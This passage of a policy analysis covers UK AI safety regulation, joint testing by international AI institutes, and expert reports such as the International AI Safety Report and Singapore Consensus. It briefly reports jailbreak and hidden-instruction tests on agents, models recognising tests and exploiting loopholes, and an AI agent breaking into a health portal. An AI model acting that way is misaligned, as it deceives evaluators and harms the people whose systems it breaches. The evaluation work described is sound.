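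The committee identifies ten gaps. The UK has not defined which harms and levels of risk are acceptable. No public body has a statutory right of access to models, and no independent body is required to verify developers' safety claims. Companies face too few controls on how they train, contain and internally use unreleased models, and they do not have to provide evidence of safety before release or report incidents. The government lacks the power to restrict or halt a deployment, and safeguards are too weak for releases that cannot be reversed, such as open-weight models. People harmed by AI have inadequate means of redress, and whistleblowers have inadequate protection.

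To close the gaps, the committee wants both legislation aimed at known risks and a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm. The duty to prevent harm could cover dangers that nobody listed in advance, but courts and companies would have to work out what it required. A list of specific duties would be clearer but go out of date sooner. The committee also suggests new digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention on AI safety.

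The committee says that decisions about acceptable risk must rest with the government, which answers to Parliament, and that the institute's access to talent and cooperation with companies need protection. This fits well with keeping enforcement outside the institute. Another parliamentary committee, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, had already proposed an oversight body "with teeth" and rules for the whole AI supply chain (Woollacott, 2026, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*). Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), found that many regulators deal with some harms from AI but none coordinates the work, and that powerful developers can pass liability on to the businesses that use their systems.

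### The government's position and the institute's letter

Governments normally reply to a Commons committee within two months, which in this case means by mid-January 2027. Labour's 2024 manifesto, quoted in Ritchie's *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, promised binding regulation of the few companies that develop the most powerful models. But in autumn 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. A lawyer told Breese that this overstated the law, since a developer who trains on unlicensed material risks a civil lawsuit but is unlikely to commit a crime. Narayan's argument also does not address models that companies train abroad and sell in Britain.

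On 29 November, the institute's directors warned the prime minister that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). They said it was highly uncertain how far this would go and whether AI could eventually build better AI without any human involvement. They also believed, again with high uncertainty, that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them.

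The letter also says that "current safety techniques have significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The article, a Reuters report, also attributes to the letter the statement that self-improving AI had come "a lot closer in recent months", but in the transcript that Byrne published, Burnham says those words himself after he finishes quoting the letter.

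Burnham read from the letter in parliament the next day and had it published that afternoon. The institute had therefore easily reached the head of government, and its uncertain, technical warning was in a form he could use. His response shows the limits of his powers over the companies. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists calls to company leaders, a request for transparency and a new cabinet committee on AI, which Burnham will chair. He also set out principles for an international agreement, including quick reporting of incidents and independent checks on developers, but none of these principles yet binds a developer. Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, said the principles echoed his committee's report.

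The only bill in the announcement, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, would require reports of serious cyberattacks within 24 hours. It covers essential services such as health, energy and water, as well as data centres and managed IT providers. In a House of Lords debate on 4 June, a peer had contrasted this legislation with the government's hesitation over AI safety (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The bill's reporting duty falls mainly on organisations under attack. It might not apply if an AI agent broke into a British government portal, because the government has so far promised only to review whether the bill should cover its own services.

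### Whether the tester should also be the regulator

The strongest reason to join the two roles is speed. A body that tests models and can also issue orders doesn't have to explain its findings to a second organisation, wait for that organisation to hire someone who understands the evidence, or persuade it that the findings matter. The same staff can decide what further information they need and demand it. A separate regulator may also lack the confidence to challenge a company's engineers. If the UK created one now, it would probably have to recruit from the institute.

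The main argument for separating testing from enforcement is that companies are likely to volunteer less to a body that can fine them. If an engineer's passing remark about a weak safeguard could become evidence against her company, its lawyers would probably want to attend every meeting. Taylor describes the institute as treading a "delicate path" as calls for regulation grow.

Keeping testing separate from enforcement can also protect the science. Once a test result can block a product worth billions, companies will contest every detail of it in court, and testers may avoid new methods that are informative but hard to defend. A regulator that has allowed a model to stay on sale has a reason to play down later evidence against it, while a separate institute can publish that evidence without admitting a mistake.

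Civil aviation has long separated accident investigation from regulation. In the UK, the Air Accidents Investigation Branch finds out why an aircraft crashed, while the Civil Aviation Authority makes and enforces the rules. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on international aviation, states that investigations exist to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. Investigators cannot ground an aircraft type, but they can make safety recommendations, and recipients have 90 days to report what they have done or plan to do.

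This separation works because the investigators can enter a crash site, take the flight recorders and require witnesses to answer questions, and because the regulator that receives their recommendations can ground aircraft. The British AI institute has the same separation, but it has no right to the evidence, there is no regulator of frontier models to receive its recommendations, and nobody has a duty to answer them.

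Aviation is a weaker argument for separating testers from regulators before release. The regulator decides whether a new aircraft design is safe enough to carry passengers, based on tests it has supervised. Testing an AI model before release is more like this process than like a crash investigation. But combining the roles does not guarantee good judgement. The American regulator approved the Boeing 737 MAX after leaving much of the checking to Boeing, and two of the aircraft later crashed within five months of each other. Even a regulator with full powers needs enough experts of its own to disagree with the company.

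The UK would probably do better with a separate regulator that has a legal link to the institute. The institute would have to report any finding above an agreed level of danger, and the regulator would have a few days to act or explain in writing why it had not. Companies would then talk less freely than they do now, because they would know that some of what they shared could lead to an order. Aviation limits a similar problem by restricting access to witness statements and cockpit recordings, while investigators publish their conclusions. The institute could likewise send the regulator its test results and keep its conversations with the company's engineers confidential.

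## How institutes work together across borders

A legal link between an institute and a regulator would help within one country, but developers sell the same models in many countries. If a dozen institutes each tested every new model alone, they would repeat much of the same work and might publish results that nobody could compare. Governments try to avoid this through a network of institutes and through agreements between pairs of countries.

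### The International Network

The network that leaders agreed on at the Seoul summit began work in November 2024. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the network's ten members as of July 2026: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. Germany and Italy joined the Seoul agreement but are not members in their own right. Kenya, which was not part of that agreement, joined the network in time for its launch.

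No Chinese body belongs to the network. The American and British institutes test Chinese open-weight models, but they need no help from China's own AI Safety Network to do it.

In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping "AI Safety Institutes" from the name. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a response to the pace of AI development and names the UK as the network's coordinator. The new name describes the work fairly well, since members compare ways of measuring models but do not jointly decide which models are safe to release.

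UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out eight points on which members agreed after meeting in San Diego. For example, they agreed that evaluators should decide what a test is for before designing it, describe their methods fully enough for others to repeat them, and include estimates of uncertainty. By the time they met again in Seoul in July 2026, members had completed their first guidance document, written for independent evaluators. It covers how to choose benchmarks, which settings make two evaluations comparable, how to get a model to perform at its best, and how to keep records. Members plan to work on agents next.

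### The joint testing exercises

The network has published three joint exercises, all dated between November 2024 and July 2025. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) recorded what each member did in these exercises and found no later ones.

The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first joint exercise, which was a pilot. It produced results in Swahili and Yoruba, but Adan and colleagues found no record of an African role in the analysis.

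Singapore led the second joint test in February 2025, which examined whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, including English, French, Telugu and Kiswahili. Members translated more than 6,000 prompts, which covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages on Moonshot, its free testing tool. A third language model judged whether each answer was acceptable, and fluent speakers of each language checked its judgements.

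The human reviewers accepted an average of 85 percent of one model's answers and 74 percent of the other's. Answers in other languages were usually a little less safe than those in English, and the models were weakest against jailbreaks. On privacy, though, both models did worse in English than in their best other language. The automated judge disagreed with the reviewers on 19 percent of the Japanese answers and 15 percent of the Telugu ones. The judge often accepted answers because they opened with a warning, even though they then gave the harmful information.

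The third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents. Singapore led work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led work on cybersecurity, according to the joint report, *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). In *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), Australia's Department of Industry also names Japan as a leader, but the joint report does not. Australia had no safety institute at the time, so it drew on researchers at its national science agency and several smaller organisations.

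In the fraud and leakage tests, two models used simulated tools to attempt 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks openly asked for help with a crime. Others hid a malicious instruction in material the agent would read, or made an innocent request that a careless agent could handle unsafely. One model passed 46 percent of the tasks on average and the other 23 percent. Two automated judges disagreed with human reviewers on 15 to 41 percent of tasks, depending on the judge and the language, usually by being more lenient.

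In the cybersecurity tests, the UK, the EU AI Office and Australia ran two openly released models on the same two sets of hacking exercises. They started with common settings, then each varied different ones. The choice of exercises affected the scores most. Changing the instructions made no significant difference, and raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no extra successes. One model did worse at higher "temperature", a setting that makes output more random.

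Faults in the tests were a bigger concern. In one of the two test sets, a search of the records found signs of missing files, failed connections or similar problems in 13 percent of one model's failed attempts and 40 percent of the other's. In one task the instructions misnamed a file, which directly caused four of ten attempts to fail. A laboratory that fixed such faults would get higher scores from the same models.

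### Who does the work

In all three exercises, the leading institutes ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya contributed ten fraud tasks to the third exercise, including phishing and impersonation, but Singapore ran them. Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any exercise. Since Canada is a wealthy country, national wealth cannot fully explain this division of labour. The United States did not take part in the third exercise.

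Adan and colleagues argue that an institute that supplies only tasks and translations may be unable to repeat an evaluation without its partners. They want every participant to have direct access to the models and to lead part of the work. The records do not show whether Kenya and Canada wanted a larger role. A single operator makes results easier to compare, but the automated judges in the third exercise were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya's staff were well placed to notice the Kiswahili errors but had little control over the judges.

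Singapore helped lead all three exercises. Its staff also wrote the guides that other institutes used to mark answers in the second exercise and in the fraud and leakage tests. Singapore has little leverage over foreign developers but has had a good deal of influence over how other governments' testers work.

### One test in two laboratories

A smaller project by Singapore and South Korea provides the clearest evidence on whether results transfer between institutes. Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, report that each institute wrote six everyday tasks, then ran all twelve on software it had built separately. In one task, an assistant had to send a meeting summary to a partner company without revealing that its employer was thinking of suing that company.

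Each institute ran three models ten times on every task. A run was fully successful only if the agent met every criterion for doing the job and protecting data. The table shows the percentage of fully successful runs.

| Model | Singapore's tasks, run in Singapore | Singapore's tasks, run in Korea | Korea's tasks, run in Singapore | Korea's tasks, run in Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16.7 | 15.0 | 21.4 | 20.0 |
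| B | 58.3 | 35.0 | 36.4 | 31.7 |
| C | 23.3 | 26.7 | 19.2 | 18.3 |

In five of the six comparisons, the two institutes' results were within five points of each other, which is encouraging for software built independently. The exception was Model B on Singapore's tasks, where the gap was 23 points. With 60 runs on each side, chance alone would seldom produce a gap that large. Model B protected data almost perfectly in both institutes' tests, so the difference came from how often it completed the tasks correctly.

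Baek and colleagues did not isolate the cause, but the set-ups differed in several ways. Both institutes used a language model to simulate the user giving instructions, but in Singapore the agent and simulated user took turns, while in Korea the agent had to decide when to ask the user something. Singapore's tools were imitations or local copies of real ones, whereas some of Korea's connected to live services.

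Rules about which runs to count also affect the scores. On Korea's tasks, Model C met 90 percent of the criteria for correct work when Singapore tested it and 74 percent when Korea did. Singapore left out eight of the model's 60 runs because they did not finish within the limit, while Korea left out none. If Singapore had counted every criterion in those eight runs as failed, its figure would have been 79 percent, and most of the gap would have disappeared. But the same adjustment widens the gap for Model A from four points to nine, so the excluded runs explain only part of the differences in scores.

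Law and culture can also change the result. In the second network exercise, Canada's reviewers found that one prompt meant to test copyright violations involved T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016. An answer that would be unacceptable in one country could therefore be harmless in another. Small samples add noise too. The fraud and leakage results came from a single run of 156 tasks per language, so a pass rate of 46 percent has a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

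### What agreement on method would require

Two institutes that want comparable results need to use the same version of a model and the same settings, including the token limit. They need to give it equivalent tools, check that each task can be solved, and have native speakers check translations. They also have to agree in advance how many times to repeat each test, what to do with unfinished runs, and how to mark a safety criterion that the agent never had a chance to break. In one Korean task, an agent read the titles of some files but never opened them. The automated judge gave it credit for protecting the secrets inside, but a human reviewer said this had not been tested.

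The network's guidance covers several of these points, including settings, scoring criteria and logs. Members have found it harder to agree on a template for reports. After the San Diego meeting, they still disagreed about how flexible it should be, because evaluations vary so much. Even a short list of mandatory items would help, because readers could then see which institutes had left out unfinished runs.

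If laboratories used identical set-ups, a fault in the shared software would affect every result. Baek and colleagues deliberately kept some differences between their two laboratories. Both laboratories found that Model B protected data best, and this finding is stronger because it did not depend on one set-up. Institutes probably need common reporting rules more than identical equipment.

### Agreements between two countries

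Two institutes can start work on a narrow question without waiting for eight others. For example, the Singapore AI Safety Institute has worked with Japan on translating local safety tests, and with Canada to study whether automated judges are consistent across languages.

Governments often put cooperation between their institutes into a written agreement. The UK and Singapore signed a memorandum in November 2024 that covers safety research, international standards, knowledge exchange between their institutes, and testing throughout an AI product's life, according to Thian in *Singapore and UK governments partner on AI safety efforts*. The agreement involves the two institutes, Singapore's IMDA, and what was then the British science and technology ministry. It therefore includes both the officials who write guidance and the testers, but none of the four areas includes a commitment to act on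 test results.

The UK and Canada renewed their 2024 partnership on 13 October 2026, two days after news that the UK institute could again test American models early. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) lists three priorities: working on compatible security standards, sharing more information, and holding regular exchanges on frontier capabilities, emerging risks and evaluation methods. The two governments agreed only to explore joint work through staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.

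Staff exchanges could be among the most useful parts of the cooperation if they happen, because much of what an experienced tester knows, such as how to tell a weak model from a broken test, is hard to put in a report. But Canada could not have replaced the access the UK lost that autumn, because no Canadian company trains frontier models.

### What blocks cooperation

Institutes cannot share everything they know. A good set of questions about biological weapons could help someone build such a weapon, and a test loses its value if developers train models on it. Canada's institute has argued for being as open as possible about an evaluation's purpose and methods, while using "selective disclosure" to withhold dangerous datasets and details of jailbreaks. Much of the published joint work avoids the problem by using public benchmarks and models that anyone can download. The institutes have learned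 a lot about evaluation methods this way, but little about unreleased models.

The UK and Canada plan to send sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing alliance that also includes Australia, New Zealand and the United States. Only four of the ten members of the international network of AI safety institutes belong to the alliance, so other members, such as Singapore, Japan and Kenya, cannot assume that a warning sent this way will reach them.

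Members also have different jobs. The EU AI Office enforces a law, so a developer that shows an unreleased model to the British institute may want a promise that the results will not reach the Office. CFG pointed out in 2024 that the EU and Singaporean bodies had to balance safety against encouraging the use of AI, while the more specialised institutes did not.

The network has no power over developers and cannot make a member act on a finding. At the Seoul summit, governments and companies promised to develop shared thresholds for severe risk, and CFG expected leaders to confirm them in Paris in February 2025. National prohibitions offer little basis for such thresholds. Schwab and colleagues found that these prohibitions address what people do with a system nearly four times more often than what the system can do.

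Countries compete with their allies as well as their opponents. NIST (2026) promised that its AI centre would "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network, as well as high standards of measurement. Most national agencies would do the same, though less openly. The White House went much further that autumn when it asked American companies to withhold new models from the British institute, which belongs to the network and coordinates it.

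### Whether practice can converge without treaties

Schwab and colleagues summarise two views of where this cooperation is heading. Hodes (2026) expects "convergence through practice", in which voluntary commitments gradually become shared assessments, similar standards and market expectations that work much like regulation. Wilkinson and colleagues (2026), at the London think tank Chatham House, are more doubtful. They argue that meaningful coordination is impossible while private companies hold the data on what models can do, rivalry rules out binding commitments, and institutions cannot enforce anything. They think coordination will become possible only after a cross-border AI crisis, and only where governments have existing institutions to build on.

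On measurement, the network's record supports the first view. Within two years and without a treaty, ten members with different mandates agreed on principles and a guidance document. Their tools are also spreading. Korea ran its half of the data-leakage tests on Inspect, the British institute's software. A hospital or bank in any member country could ask a supplier for tests that follow the network's guidance, and a supplier with many such customers would have a commercial reason to comply.

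The network's members have moved closer on measurement but not on action, and the evidence on this point favours the sceptics. If the members all agreed that a model on sale was dangerous, the EU could order its withdrawal, but Britain and Singapore could only ask the developer to act.

The events of 2026 partly tested the prediction about a crisis. An American company's agent broke into an Australian health portal, a cross-border incident that did little direct harm. Canada convened a meeting of like-minded ministers on AI safety on 18 September. Three days later its prime minister, Mark Carney, signed a Call for Control of Frontier AI Models launched at the UN General Assembly. The UK has promised to put AI at the centre of its G20 presidency in 2027. None of this has yet produced a body with enforcement powers, but if a worse incident changed governments' minds, they could build on a working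 network of testers.

Enforcement could be national instead. Each country could require developers to have their models tested by the common method, and regulators could accept one another's results, as they do for many manufactured goods. The UK and Canada plan to develop standards meant to allow this recognition. A developer would then face one set of tests instead of ten, which should make the requirement easier to accept. But this approach needs national laws that require the tests, and neither the UK nor Canada has such a law.

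## How researchers from different countries agree on evidence and priorities

Two institutes can agree on how to test a model and still disagree about which dangers matter most. Since 2023, researchers from rival countries have tried to answer that question in joint texts. Some summarise evidence, and others set research priorities. None binds a government, so their influence depends largely on whether officials trust the people who wrote them.

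### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit asked for a shared scientific account of what advanced AI can do and what risks it poses. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, has chaired the work from the start. His team published an interim version in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

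Two lead writers and 31 others drafted the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) under its chair, and outside specialists commented on early drafts. The team then sent a combined draft to senior scientific advisers, to reviewers from companies and civil society, and to an Expert Advisory Panel nominated by 29 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich countries). The company reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which build many of the models the report assesses. The writers used the feedback "where appropriate" and made the final decisions about the text.

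A government can therefore choose a reviewer, and the reviewer can object to a sentence, but neither can remove the sentence. Governments have more control over the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Oweke writes in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that they help to define the questions, review drafts and approve the summary for policymakers. A government that has approved a summary cannot easily disown it later. But an IPCC assessment takes six to seven years, and approval has become harder as climate change has become more political.

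The AI report has closer ties to governments than its procedure suggests. Nine of the 14 people named in its secretariat work for the UK's AI Security Institute, and the British Crown owns the copyright. Some of the nominated reviewers are also officials. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), lists Canada's chief science adviser and a member of the EU AI Office alongside university professors. The officials have no veto, but they can warn the writers which passages their governments will find hard to accept.

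When experts disagree, the report often gives a range of possibilities. The 2026 edition, for example, says that AI progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow down, continue at its current pace or accelerate dramatically, but it does not give the number of experts who hold each view. The report also includes a disclaimer that the text does not necessarily represent the views of any individual contributor, including the chair.

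Bengio's team limited the 2026 International AI Safety Report to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities, dropping the previous edition's coverage of bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. They found that testing before release had become less reliable, because models more often recognise a test and exploit its loopholes. They also reported that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

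The report makes no policy recommendations, but it describes an "evidence dilemma" that officials face. If they act early, they may lock in rules that do not work, and if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave the public exposed.

Several governments have promoted the report. British and Indian ministers wrote forewords to the 2026 edition, and India arranged to showcase it at the AI summit it hosted that February. *International AI safety report 2026*, from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, presents the report as scientific information to support policymaking. This shows that governments consider the report respectable, but it is weak evidence that any of them decided anything differently because of it.

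The United States backed the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report but declined to back the 2026 edition. American researchers stayed involved, and about a third of the 33 writers led by Yoshua Bengio work at American institutions. The loss is therefore more political than scientific, since US officials can now dismiss the report because their government had no part in it.

### The Singapore Consensus

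The Singapore Consensus, which came out of a conference in April 2025, lists what researchers should study next, while Bengio's team summarises what they already know. According to the organisers' own account, *Strengthening global AI Safety*, more than 100 experts from 11 countries took part. Participants included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and academics from MIT, Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

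The 2025 text divides technical safety research into three areas:

- **Risk assessment:** measuring how likely and how severe a harm is, and giving outside testers secure ways to check.
- **Development:** specifying how a system should behave, building it that way and verifying the result.
- **Control:** monitoring a system after its release and intervening when something goes wrong.

With an AI agent that makes payments, researchers in the first area might measure how often it pays the wrong person under realistic conditions. Those in the second might train it to ignore instructions hidden in an invoice, and those in the third might build a way to stop it halfway through a transfer. The areas are meant to work as layers of defence, so that one can catch failures that another misses.

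A second conference in May 2026 led to a new edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026). It added a fourth area, societal resilience, because the growing number of incidents showed that prevention alone was not enough. This area includes reporting incidents, patching critical software faster and screening orders for synthetic DNA. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, including giving them only the access they need and making sure people can interrupt them.

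Of the fourteen people on the 2026 steering committee, five work at Chinese institutions, four at American ones, three in Singapore and two in Canada. The wider list of contributors includes staff from Alibaba, Huawei, ByteDance and the Shanghai AI Lab, as well as from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft. Everyone took part as an individual, so the text does not bind these companies.

The contributors include nobody from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai, although the new edition makes the safety of open-weight models like theirs a priority. The British and American institutes tested both companies' open-weight models in 2026. Nobody from the American government's testing centre contributed either, while the British, Japanese and Korean institutes and the EU AI Office all had staff among the contributors.

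The organisers started from existing research agendas, including Bengio's report. They sent a draft to the steering committee and all participants, then revised it over several rounds to keep the points of broad agreement. They describe no vote and no way to register dissent. Singapore's government took part in the work through IMDA, which had a seat on the steering committee and supplied four of the seven members of the secretariat.

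Casper and Mindermann excluded policy research, which makes agreement much easier. The contributors include employees of leading developers and a member of ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. These contributors can agree that the world needs better tests for deceptive models without agreeing on whether anyone should build more powerful models.

### The UN panel and the International Dialogues

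The United Nations has a scientific panel on AI with a more formal mandate. The General Assembly created it in 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026 on the Secretary-General's recommendation. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that more than 2,600 people were candidates. The Assembly approved the appointments by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The American representative called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN’s mandate and competence".

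The Trump administration does not want international bodies to set AI standards that Russia and China could shape. But Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) reports that a State Department official saw some value in working with other countries on real-world harms.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, after three months of work that included a three-day in-person meeting and more than 60 online meetings. The panel had full discretion over the content. The report represents a "broad consensus", and no member is expected to endorse every point. The co-chairs, Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, chose not to recommend policies. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the co-chairs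 argued recommendations would politicise the panel's work on evidence.

A panel that avoids recommendations can still face doubts about its independence. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) point out that the panel is mandated to document disagreement as well as consensus, but that its report mostly glosses over disagreement. They also could not tell how the panel had chosen its topics. The panel's report names its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) without giving amounts or conditions, and it doesn't include declarations of members' interests.

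Tucker and colleagues say that this is not evidence of improper influence. They do not oppose the panel, and one of them, Virginia Dignum, served on the UN body that recommended creating it. The gaps also have a political cause. Governments could not agree on detailed rules and left the panel to write its own, according to Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. Developing countries had wanted governments to have some say in how the panel works, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Nearly everyone wanted to keep technology companies at a distance, but four of the panel's 40 members have their main jobs at large American ones.

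The Manushya Foundation, a human rights group, calls the UN panel redundant because UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union already work on AI. Bengio's team narrowed the scope of its report, partly to complement the UN's work, so the report and the panel now overlap less.

Scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety have been more outspoken. In these private meetings, held since 2023, senior scientists from China and Western countries agree on and sign statements. In Beijing in March 2024, they proposed red lines, including that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. In Venice that September, they called on countries to set up authorities that could detect and respond to AI emergencies. A small, invited group can agree on such demands more easily than a panel of 40 people from every region, but governments can also more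 readily ignore the group because they had no part in choosing its members.

| | Who chooses the participants | What governments can do | How disagreement appears | Recommends policy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | The chair leads the writers; governments nominate some reviewers | Comment through their nominees | Often as a range of possible outcomes | No |
| Singapore Consensus | The organisers | Take part through individual officials; Singapore helps run it | Mostly left out | No, only research priorities |
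| UN panel | The General Assembly | Appoint the members | A disclaimer that members need not endorse every point | No |
| International Dialogues | The organisers | Nothing formal | Participants can decline to sign | Yes |

### Who is missing

Researchers in Africa and Latin America are more often reviewers than authors. The 29 countries that nominated advisers for the 2026 safety report include three in Africa (Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda) and three in Latin America (Brazil, Chile and Mexico). Among the report's 33 writers, those who list an institution all work for one in North America or Europe, except one at Concordia AI in Beijing. Asia is much better represented in the Singapore Consensus, but none of that document's 2026 contributors is from a university or ministry in Africa or Latin America.

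The UN panel is the most balanced of these groups. Eight of its 40 members are from African countries and four from Latin America and the Caribbean. Nationality is an imperfect measure of balance, though, because some members have built their careers abroad. The Senegalese member, Adji Bousso Dieng, is at Princeton, and the Nigerian member, Rita Orji, is at Dalhousie University in Canada. They bring knowledge of their home countries, but appointing them does less to build research institutions there than appointing researchers who work in those countries.

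Who takes part matters because people disagree about what is urgent. The UN received more than 1,500 written submissions before its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group whose top priority was capacity-building, which means developing the skills, computers and institutions a country needs to use and oversee AI. Most other groups put safety first. A text written mainly by safety researchers in rich countries will probably do the same.

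More seats may not be enough to change the agenda. Tucker and colleagues found that although the UN panel was diverse, it emphasized frontier AI and catastrophic risk and covered the everyday harms of existing systems in much less depth. They noted that this matches the research interests of some of the panel's most prominent members. The panel may have had good reasons for its choice, but outsiders cannot tell because there is no published method.

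### What agreement is worth

Agreed texts give officials a common vocabulary. The Singapore Consensus, for example, separates verification (checking that a system meets its specification) from validation (checking that the specification is what people need). A system could pass the first check and fail the second, so two regulators who used the words differently might wrongly think they had agreed on a test.

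These texts also help officials defend their policies. A minister who wants developers to test for biological risks can cite a report reviewed by nominees of 29 governments, including China's, which is harder to dismiss than a campaign group's publication. Tanner and colleagues summarise a July 2026 policy discussion in which participants saw international forums converging on a shared set of risks, partly because Bengio's report and the UN panel's had identified similar ones.

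That convergence is weaker evidence than it seems, because many of the same people work on several of the texts, and a blind spot they share could appear in all of them. Bengio chairs the safety report, co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the Singapore steering committee. Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang advise on the safety report, sit on the Singapore committee and have taken part in the International Dialogues. Stephen Casper and Sören Mindermann, two of the lead writers in Singapore, also worked on Bengio's report.

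Hidden disagreement is also a problem for officials, because a minister deciding whether to spend money on a risk would want to know whether nearly all experts take it seriously or only half. Tucker and colleagues recommend that the UN panel set out competing views with the reasons for each, and state its confidence in each finding. The panel calls its first report a baseline for wider consultation, so it could still do this in the comprehensive report the United Nations (2026) expects in 2027.

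Annual reports also go out of date quickly. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. The UN panel cites an estimate that the length of such tasks doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, tasks would become three to eight times as long in a year, so a figure that was right at publication would be far too low by the next edition.

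The organisers have responded by publishing more often. Bengio's team issued a first "Key Update" in October 2025 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, in *International AI Safety Report 2025*) and a second before the 2026 edition. In AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, the team says it aims to give decision-makers timely updates. The UN panel plans short briefs on single topics, and the Singapore Conference on AI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls itself a "living document". However, Oweke notes that the UN's briefs will get less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports.

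Rivals may also agree only on questions that both can safely discuss. Casper and Mindermann openly look for "areas of mutual interest", where sharing research gives little away to a competitor. They compare this with Boeing and Airbus, which compete for sales but work together on safety information and standards. Priorities chosen this way could favour research that is easy to share over research on the most serious dangers.

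The 2026 edition partly answers this objection. It also covers subjects on which companies and countries compete, and developers would not welcome some of its priorities. One is finding ways for outside authorities to know when a company is using a powerful model internally, before any release. But a developer can agree that someone should research this without taking on any of the considerable burden of letting the authorities in.

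Casper and Mindermann write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. They accept that better methods will not be enough unless developers have stronger incentives to use them and someone holds them accountable. The Consensus does not cover research on how governments could give developers a reason to use such methods.

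## How research partnerships influence the design of institutions

Scientists address their joint texts to all governments, but researchers can also help shape a single country's institutions by comparing how other countries built theirs, doing research for a new institute, or working for its government. Claims of such influence are hard to prove because officials seldom record where they got an idea.

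### Expert communities and policy transfer

In 1992 the political scientist Peter Haas described "epistemic communities", networks of experts who share an understanding of how a problem works and what counts as good evidence, along with some values and policy aims. Officials consult these experts about technical problems they don't understand. The experts then influence how officials see the problem, and even what officials think their country's interests are.

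AI safety researchers partly fit this description. They broadly agree on what makes a good test, and ministers are uncertain enough about frontier models to need advice. But the researchers agree less about values and about whether catastrophic risks matter more than everyday harms, so a government can often choose experts whose views suit it.

The political scientists David Dolowitz and David Marsh study "policy transfer", in which one government uses knowledge of another's policies or institutions to design its own. They write that a transfer can fail because the borrower knows too little about how the original works, leaves out something that made it succeed, or ignores differences between the two countries. A government that copied the British institute's tests without its hiring rules and computing power would be making the second mistake.

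Academics can help a government adopt an institutional design from another country by writing the comparison that a ministry works from. But governments can also do this without academics, since a minister can get the idea from another minister at a summit.

### Four channels

Academics in several countries can shape a governance body through comparative studies that officials use as templates, jointly funded research programmes, universities that form part of the institute's structure, and people who move between university and government.

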